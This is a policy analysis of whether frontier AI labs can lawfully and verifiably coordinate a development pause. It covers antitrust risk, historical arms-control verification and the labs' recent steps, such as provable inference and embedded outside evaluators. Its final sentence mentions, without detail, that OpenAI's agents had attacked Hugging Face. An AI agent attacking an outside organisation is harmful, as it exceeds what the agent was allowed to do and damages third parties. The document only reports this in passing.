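A legal requirement gives the labs the strongest assurance, at least within one country. Each lab would only have to believe that the regulator would catch and punish rivals that broke the law, not that those rivals had good intentions. Amodei's November outline for legislation would work roughly this way. But an American law would not stop a lab in China, and if the labs did not fear the regulator, the law would give them little more assurance than public pressure does.

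### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Companies can break this rule only by making an agreement, so a lab that pauses on its own judgement does not break it, even if its rivals then pause for their own reasons.

If companies have agreed, a court usually applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal "per se", or automatically, whatever the companies' reasons. Price fixing between rivals is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too.

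Courts and regulators are suspicious of such agreements because companies can profit from them at their customers' expense. If the leading labs all stopped improving their models, each could save huge sums on training and keep charging for subscriptions without losing customers to the others. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the labs had stopped out of fear for humanity or to save money.

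Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause could look like this kind of deal, since rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell new models. The pause would be automatically illegal if a court treated it as a limit on output. He finds that the legal risk varies with how firmly the labs commit. The table applies his reasoning to the researchers' pledge, the two kinds of pledge by labs, and Alaga and Schuett's four versions.

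| Design | What a lab could rely on | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on its rivals | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| One lab's conditional pledge | Published terms, but only once rivals accept them | Low at first, higher if rivals accept |
| Threshold pledge by labs | Nobody stops until enough have signed | High |
| Researchers' pledge | A count of willing staff | Unclear, and higher if managers take part |
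| Pausing agreement | A contract with monitoring and penalties | High, possibly illegal automatically |
| Mutual auditor | One outside body tests, notifies and ends the pause | Lower than a direct agreement, but real |
| Legal requirement | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | Low |

It is unclear whether the mutual auditor arrangement would be legal. Alaga and Schuett imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but stressed that they were not experts in antitrust law. Felstead agrees that the arrangement would be easier to defend than a contract between the labs. But he points out that if one company's model failed a test, another company would still have to withhold its own product, so the separate contracts would have much the same effect as a joint one.

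It is harder to say whether the researchers' pledge would be legal. American law protects much collective action by workers from antitrust claims, but that protection grew out of disputes over pay and conditions and might not cover a walkout meant to slow down a product. If a lab's managers encouraged the walkout, the lab would appear to be using its staff to reach an agreement with its rivals.

Felstead also explains why better designs tend to be riskier. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies agreed and what they agreed to do, and every clause in the sample pledge that would reassure a competitor would help with that. A firm commitment is evidence of an agreement. So is a duty to notify rivals, because companies acting independently would have no reason to accept one. Verification gives each lab proof that the others are complying, and penalties show that all of them regarded the terms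 as binding.

### Would a court accept safety as a reason?

The labs might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price for work by arguing that such competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that its own competition was too dangerous.

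A pause seems open to the same objection, since its purpose is to keep competition from moving too fast. Felstead thinks AI may differ because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a closely monitored pause that began only when a model failed a test.

The labs could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it used the rule of reason because teams must agree on some rules to play each other at all. The comparison is weak because the labs already sell AI models without any agreement to pause. The Court also ruled against the NCAA.

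The cost of defending an antitrust suit might deter even a lab that expected to win. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and other customers can bring further suits. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. Felstead therefore expects fear of a lawsuit to discourage some cooperation that would have been legal.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

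On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that subscriptions are worth less if the companies agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

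The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

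The plaintiffs also argue that the companies asked for a waiver because they knew they were coordinating, and that they went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

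The September statements were too vague to give a rival much assurance. That vagueness may help the labs' defence, because it is hard to prove an agreement when nobody can say what the parties agreed to do. The labs would be much harder to defend if their leaders had published matching copies of the sample pledge. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the suit had not established what the labs may say to one another.

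### Is the call for an exemption a ruse?

Congress could remove the risk by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an exemption for AI to a defence bill. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow development together, which was broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors.

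Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao go further than the administration in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They do not object to the labs discussing safety, and propose a way to structure such talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their position implies that the labs can talk about safety without an exemption.

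Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, attacked the wider lobbying campaign in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She wrote that the companies wanted immunity from collusion law, their own regulator and a bar on state AI laws, all of which would free them from existing legal limits. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

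A company could consistently ask for both, because it might want regulation in the long run and permission to cooperate until then. The breadth of the request is better evidence for the critics. A lab that wanted only to compare test results or agree on a six-month pause could ask for an exemption limited to those activities, with a time limit and a government observer. A broad exemption could also protect agreements that had little to do with safety.

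But "ruse" is too strong a word if it means that the legal problem is invented. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI labs, yet he thinks their lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint pause, even one with reliable verification. The September lawsuit supports his view, since the plaintiffs sued over statements far looser than any real agreement. The critics have a stronger case when a lab cites antitrust law as its reason for not doing things the law already allows.

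Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they thought guidance from the agencies would help. The panel held a wide range of political views. One expert mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned that if the agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon face requests to weigh every other social goal too. At least one accepted that explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

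Felstead prefers something narrower. He suggested earlier in Lawfare that Congress could create protected categories of safety cooperation, perhaps copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. That might cover warnings about a dangerous model, but not obviously a promise to stop training one. For a pause, he thinks the cleanest answer is a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

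### What the labs can do without an exemption

A lab can pause alone without breaking section 1 if it decides independently, as seems to have happened in the training halts of summer 2026. Antitrust law therefore cannot explain why a lab has not stopped by itself, although the coordination reply might.

Publishing conditions for a joint pause is probably lawful but carries some risk. The FTC can act against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival never answers. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, over remarks on a public call with investors, and Valassis settled. A lab could lower the risk by proposing its terms to the government as a rule it would support and obey. The subscribers in the September lawsuit say they do not object to companies asking officials for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

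Joint technical research is safer still. Labs that jointly build a tool for checking compute or a test for dangerous capabilities have not agreed to sell less of anything. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge genuine joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it limits what plaintiffs can recover to their actual losses if the partners have notified the agencies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting body.

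The labs would have to keep such a project separate from decisions about when to train or release their models. Engineers from two companies can work on a sensor that measures a chip's power use without telling each other what their companies plan to train. If they used the same meetings to discuss when both companies would switch on the sensor and stop training, a plaintiff could present the research as part of an agreement to pause.

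A lab that is unsure about a particular plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department tells a company how it views conduct the company is considering. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that most requests concern joint ventures or plans to share business information. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts thought these letters suited AI safety, though one asked for prompt replies and another doubted that the present agencies would handle them well. A favourable letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing, but the labs would learn whether federal enforcers regarded a particular auditor, trigger or reporting rule as a problem. They would also have to write those terms down in order to ask.

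Labs have wanted general guidance for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. In 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI labs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, urged the agencies to give more certainty about joint research, standards and safety testing.

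In July the agencies were still revising guidelines they had last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The Chamber's panel was still asking for guidance in mid-November, and the agencies appear not to have announced a result by early December. They could still say that courts should apply the rule of reason to a pause that begins only when an independent auditor finds a dangerous capability. Such guidance would make a mutual auditor less risky for the labs, although judges would not have to follow it.

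## Was verification ever built before the agreement it served?

Labs can probably build tools to check one another before they agree to pause, but they may doubt the work is worthwhile until governments want a treaty. In its June essay, Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technologies. It added that such verification systems "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and that the world does not have decades for AI.

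Governments and scientists have more than once built verification before the agreement it served. Seismologists began designing an international system for monitoring a nuclear test ban 20 years before countries signed one, and American engineers built a model checkpoint for Soviet missile factories before the INF Treaty existed. But inspectors could not enter the other side's territory until its government let them in.

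| Case | Who built the checks | Who paid | How long it took | Did one side hold back first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of test-ban monitoring | Scientists appointed by governments | Governments and research institutes | 20 years, 1976 to 1996 | Not when the work began |
| Private stations near the Soviet test site | An American charity and the Soviet Academy of Sciences | Foundations, donors and the Soviet side | Six weeks from agreement to first station | Yes, the Soviet Union had stopped testing |
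| Test-ban network | An international commission | Governments that signed the treaty | 94% of stations in place after 29 years | Yes, several nuclear powers had stopped testing |
| INF inspections | The US and Soviet governments | Both governments | Just over two years from outline to first inspection | No |
| Biological weapons | Nobody | Nobody | Never built | Yes, the United States |
| Screening of DNA orders | Five competing companies | The companies | About three years | Some companies already screened |

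### Listening for explosions

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but a small explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake or a mining blast. At a conference in Geneva in July 1958, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, each with about ten sensors, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). Governments never built them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, where they could not agree on how to check. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but a complete ban was still almost three decades away.

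Some of the equipment for verifying a complete nuclear test ban came long before the treaty. In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build a large group of seismometers in south-eastern Norway, with American funding and with such a ban in mind. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that researchers later compared the recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that the seismometers had detected every test.

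In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, to work out how countries could jointly monitor a nuclear test ban. Governments could not agree to stop testing, but they were willing to let scientists study how to verify a ban. The group ran its first international trial in 1984 and a second in the early 1990s. Its third trial tested the seismic part of the system at full scale while diplomats negotiated the treaty, which adopted that part in 1996. The treaty's designers modelled three other networks on it, which detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive material.

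The group needed political backing, but only a mandate to do research, which is much easier to obtain than a promise to stop. Dahlman, a Swedish seismologist who chaired the group for much of its life, has cited the Royal Society's proposal for "scientific cooperation to prepare the foundations for future negotiations". The test-ban experts are the best example of such cooperation, though their 20 years of work also show how long governments can study verification without stopping anything.

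### A charity's seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union unilaterally paused nuclear testing in August 1985 and offered to make the pause permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. Cochran later recalled that in October of that year Evgeny Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could put seismometers around the main Soviet test site.

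Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental charity, was already advocating stations at both countries' test sites. He presented the idea in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement six days later. Cochran explained in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that they "need not wait until a treaty was negotiated" and could put equipment in the field and find out what went wrong.

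The charity raised about $1 million in three weeks. Scientists from American universities took mostly borrowed instruments to Kazakhstan and opened the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement. By the end of August, they and their Soviet colleagues had three stations running, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Soviets drilled boreholes up to 100 metres deep for better instruments, and built housing and power lines. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the charity's first-year costs at $2.4 million. The MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and several smaller foundations provided most of the American money, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987).

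The project had trouble with both governments. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's favoured measuring method. The seismologists refused, so the two teams had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, rock samples and maps. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on shutting off the Kazakh stations around each test. A military officer flew in to seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations offline about half the time that spring.

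Cochran thought these shutdowns did little harm, because the purpose was to catch secret tests and the Soviet Union now had to warn the charity before each test. It is hard to switch off monitors in secret. The sample pledge for labs relies on the same idea in treating a lab that cuts off its evaluators as having resumed work. But no treaty required the Soviet Union to keep the stations open, so it could have ended the project at any time.

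The stations could also help correct American overestimates of the size of Soviet explosions. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet test looked larger from a distance than an American test of the same power. The most striking example in *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) is a 1965 American test in Alaska, which had a power of 80 kilotons but measured 300 by the formula based on Nevada. American officials had used inflated estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of probably breaking a 150-kiloton limit, but Cochran's early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. Good monitoring can therefore protect an honest party from a false accusation, which could otherwise end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

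In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC gave its project some of the credit, because it had persuaded several moderate members that Soviet attitudes to inspection had changed. Christopher Paine, who worked on the measure as a congressional aide, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he made such restraints reciprocal so that opponents could not call them "unilateral disarmament". House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, and American testing continued until 1992.

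Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to a ban was the unwillingness of several American administrations to stop developing new weapons, not verification. Paine had by then joined the NRDC, so he was hardly neutral. Scientists did disagree about monitoring very small tests. Cochran cited a calculation that 40 stations recording high-frequency waves, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a limit of one kiloton. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) reported that recordings from Nevada contradicted the theory that high frequencies would distinguish explosions from earthquakes. But that dispute cannot explain why the United States also took until 1990 to ratify the 150-kiloton limit, which seismologists could monitor from abroad. In the 14 years after that limit took effect, the two countries carried out about 500 underground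 tests between them.

The Soviet moratorium provides some evidence for both sides of the argument about pausing alone. It did not persuade the United States to stop testing, and the Soviet Union gave up after 19 months. But during the moratorium the Soviet Union was willing to admit foreign instruments, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. A second round of pauses went better. The Soviet Union stopped testing again in October 1991, France stopped in April 1992, and that autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt. The Cold War was over by then, so it is hard to say how much each country was responding to the others' restraint.

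### A network still waiting for its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. This makes it an assurance contract with a very demanding target. By September 2025, 35 of the 44 had ratified. The United States and China were among the nine that had not, as was Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

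The signatories set up a commission to build the monitoring system in advance, without waiting for the other nine. By June 2025 it had installed 301 of the 321 planned stations and certified 292 of them, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the results to governments. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

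Governments budgeted the equivalent of about $3.1 billion for the commission from 1997 to 2025, including about $560 million for installing and upgrading stations. The 2025 budget was $139 million, more than 30 times the 2024 grants for one family of hardware controls on AI.

The network is only partly a case of building before agreement, because by 1996 governments had settled what the treaty would forbid and where the stations would go. The commission also has no right to carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect, so inspectors could not demand to visit a country that denied testing, even if a seismometer had recorded a suspicious event there. For now, the commission can only train inspectors and hold exercises, including one it planned for Namibia in 2026.

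A working network has not been enough to bring the treaty into force. Countries that refused to ratify had reasons besides doubts about verification, such as wanting to keep the option of testing. Labs could likewise complete a verification system and then discover that some of them had never wanted to pause, though those labs could no longer use the lack of verification as an excuse.

### What Anthropic's example actually involved

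The INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Formal talks began in 1981, but the Soviet Union walked out in November 1983 as new American missiles arrived in Europe. Talks resumed in 1985. The United States presented an outline for thorough verification in February 1986, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle that October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side had accepted parts of the detailed American proposal by July 1987. The two leaders signed the treaty that December.

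The Pentagon had started preparing before any of this was certain. In 1983, the year the talks collapsed, Baker, Hart and Doherty studied the value of on-site inspection for such a treaty under a Pentagon contract. In 1986 the Pentagon urgently asked Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, for a full-scale demonstration of how to monitor a Soviet missile factory. Sandia built the demonstration site in Albuquerque in three months, with a fence with cameras, scales set into the road, and infrared beams that measured each departing vehicle to see whether a missile could fit inside.

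This demonstration became the prototype for the equipment at Votkinsk, a Soviet city where the treaty let Americans monitor a missile factory around the clock. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation visited Albuquerque to examine a full-scale model of the equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The delegation could see what the Americans would measure before any sensors reached the factory.

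American inspectors at Votkinsk faced a problem similar to that of an AI inspector, who has to tell forbidden training from permitted use on the same chips. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that negotiators agreed to let the Americans scan wagons as they left and, eight times a year, open a canister and look inside. Up to 30 inspectors could live at the site for up to 13 years, but they could never enter the factory. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah.

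In four other kinds of inspection, teams confirmed the starting numbers of missiles, watched crews destroy them, checked that bases had closed, and made up to 20 visits a year at short notice. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American planners had expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

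Anthropic's "decades" is misleading if it refers to the inspection system alone. The United States created its inspection agency in January 1988 and had inspectors at Votkinsk by early July. "Decades" better describes the background to the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent years developing satellites that could count missiles, and until the late 1980s neither had allowed the other to inspect arms on its soil. Soviet policy on inspections changed within a few years under Mikhail Gorbachev, so they did not result from a steady growth of trust.

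NATO decided in 1979 to negotiate while preparing to deploy 572 new missiles, and it went ahead with deployment when the talks stalled. Someone who thinks a lab should negotiate while keeping its lead could reasonably cite this case. But the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, did make a useful conditional pledge in August 1987, when he promised to dismantle his country's 72 Pershing IA missiles if the two superpowers scrapped theirs under the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had wanted the warheads for those missiles included, while the United States insisted that the talks could not cover another country's weapons. Kohl's promise dealt with the dispute without changing the treaty. He specified which missiles he would dismantle, how many, and on what condition, whereas the labs have not specified equivalent terms in their offers.

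The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020), but the ban on the missiles continued. The United States complained from at least 2013 that Russia was violating the ban, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might not have caught a new missile that Russia developed elsewhere, but after 2001 they had no right to look. A lab pause that lasted longer than its evaluators' access would have the same weakness.

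### A ban that nobody could check

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States was sacrificing far less than a lab would by giving up its best models. Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

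The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

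Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If he was telling the truth, the American renunciation did not reassure the people it most needed to. The United States had stopped, but it had given the Soviet Union no way to confirm it. If a lab paused without letting rivals see inside, they might not believe it either.

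Countries later tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. They began negotiating a system of declarations and visits in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and military secrets. The convention still has no inspectorate. Leaving verification for later produced a treaty quickly, but once countries had the treaty, they had less reason to accept the burden of inspections.

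Biological weapons resemble AI more closely than missiles do, because a small team can work in an ordinary-looking building with equipment that has many lawful uses. The comparison is weaker on the consequences of cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge but never gave the country a decisive advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons, whereas a lab that secretly kept training during a pause might gain a lead that the others could not close.

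### Competitors who agreed to screen their customers

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, so a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by post to show how easy it was. Some companies already checked their orders, but each in its own way, and a customer refused by one could try another.

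In 2009 five competing companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common procedure. Members would compare every gene order with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer was and keep records for at least eight years. They paid for this themselves, and no American law required it. The government was preparing guidance at the time, but the version it published in 2010 was voluntary. The consortium has since estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

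Competitors can thus set up a shared control without waiting for a law, even when outsiders who ignore it may be cheaper and faster. But the screening has not been reliable. In 2023, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The companies had agreed on what to look for but had no strong system for testing one another's screening.

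The DNA companies also had much less to lose than AI labs. Almost all their orders are harmless, so screening rarely costs them a sale, while a pause would stop labs from developing the products they compete on. The DNA companies also check their customers, whereas labs in a pause would have to let outsiders check them. A closer equivalent to DNA screening would be an agreement among AI labs to block users who ask for help with weapons.

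### Which parts needed an agreement first?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that arms control is an inadequate model for AI. The biggest technical difference is that a nuclear test sends vibrations across borders, which a country cannot prevent, while a data centre gives off no comparable signal when it trains a new model. Norway's seismometers, for example, recorded Soviet tests without Soviet permission. AI verification would therefore depend much more on access, which governments granted late, briefly or not at all in arms control.

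Another difference from the nuclear cases is that the parties would be companies. The United States and the Soviet Union could order their factories to admit inspectors and could pay for decades of research with no return. A lab has investors and may not be able to wait that long. An American lab can, however, admit evaluators without a treaty, and it can inspect a nearby competitor without visas from a hostile government. Agreements between labs in the United States and China would be closer to the nuclear cases, where even the NRDC, a privately funded group, needed Soviet approval and an American export licence.

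The decades in these histories went mostly to basic science and to waiting for leaders who wanted an agreement. Putting the equipment in place was often quick. A seismic station on borrowed instruments took six weeks, a mock factory gate took three months, and an inspection agency took less than six months. These projects were fast because seismologists already knew how to read the signals and engineers already knew how to weigh a truck. The equivalent knowledge for AI, such as how to re-run parts of a training record without being fooled, is still at the stage of small trials. In the nuclear cases, this kind of research took longer than the installation that followed, and none of it needed a treaty.

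## How much have the labs done to build a pause mechanism?

The labs could have funded research on verification without a treaty at any time since they began talking about slowing down together. By December 2026 they had made a modest start. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, Anthropic had published a prototype that might help verify limits on AI, and five frontier labs had signed a safety accord at the White House. But the labs designed most of these steps to make their own models safer or to reassure the public, and none would yet let a rival confirm that a lab had paused.

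The steps also differ in how much they require of a company. Endorsing a letter takes almost no money or effort, research takes money and staff, and a binding arrangement limits the company's freedom to change its mind.

| Step | Labs | Kind of effort | What a rival could learn about a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Endorsed by Anthropic and OpenAI | Public support | Nothing |
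| Promise to research verification, June 2026 | Anthropic | Research | Nothing until it produces tools |
| Pilot of confidential safety tests with the UK government | Anthropic | Working prototype | Results of a test, not whether training has stopped |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Anthropic | Working prototype | Which model gave a particular reply |
| Embedded evaluators, October 2026 | Anthropic | Staff and access | Potentially a lot, if the evaluators could report it |
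| Embedded assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI | Staff and access | Depends on what each assessor may examine |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary agreement | Nothing about whether training continues |
| Talks on a standards body, 2026 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Discussion | Perhaps the results of tests before release |
| Delays to training or release, autumn 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unilateral restraint | Only that no new model has come out |

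None of these steps commits a lab to pause when its rivals do, or to prove to them that it has.

### What became of Anthropic's June promise?

Anthropic promised in June to research verification and organise discussions, and said it would publish what came out of them. It gave no budget, headcount or firm deadline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work is late or what share of Anthropic's spending it receives.

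The research is the easiest part of the promise to check. On 2 November 2026, about five months after the promise, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced a reply. It came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, not the institute, but it counts towards the promise because Anthropic suggested using such proofs to verify limits on the pace of AI.

Anthropic promised to hold wider discussions about coordination and to publish the results. Private discussions are harder to check than published code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body by September, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic kept the first part of its promise, because those talks grew out of an essay by Hassabis and concerned testing models before release. Publishing FlashProve's code did not fulfil the promise to publish the results of the discussions.

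### Proving which model answered

Someone who sends a question to an AI company cannot tell which model answered it. The company, or a service that relays questions to it, could have switched to a cheaper model, or an attacker could have altered the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic solution. The company publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove that the committed model generated each reply, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

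The researchers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish three properties of the method. A correct proof is always accepted, a lab has almost no chance of getting a false one accepted, and the proof does not reveal the model's weights. The last property would let a lab answer a rival's question without giving away its secrets.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the prototype is still slow. One H100 chip can process about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a proof for a 1,024-token request takes roughly nine seconds, and checking it takes about 17 seconds more. Per chip, the proofs take about 72 times as much work as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16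 million requests.

Proving every reply would be too expensive for any company, but proving a random sample might be enough. If an inspector asked for proofs of one reply in every 1,000, chosen at random after the company had recorded them all, the proofs would add about 7% to the cost of running the model. If the company had used a different model for 1% of its replies, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that the company could not prove.

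FlashProve could help enforce the AI Futures Project's suggestion that labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. A lab could prove that an old model had answered its engineers' requests. But it could also run a newer model on other chips and leave those requests out of its records. FlashProve would not detect this, and it cannot detect training either. An inspector would still need to account for all the lab's chips, so FlashProve would be only one part of a verification system. Anthropic likewise wrote that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for verifying pacing, and it also suggested uses in consumer products and internal security.

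The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights Meta has published, not on Claude. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the version checked in Lean and the code that runs may not match exactly. The code is public, so rivals can look for mismatches themselves, and they would probably insist on doing so before relying on it.

FlashProve was a small project, and its announcement lists eight authors: two Anthropic employees, two people in Anthropic's fellowship programmes, and four from universities and other organisations. A team of that size can make progress on one verification method, but verifying a pause would take several methods.

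### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The embedded evaluators come closest to the inspectors a pause would need. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September, he said one possible choice was METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models.

METR's team had begun work by 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for the team and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

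METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive details. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower publishing rights. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

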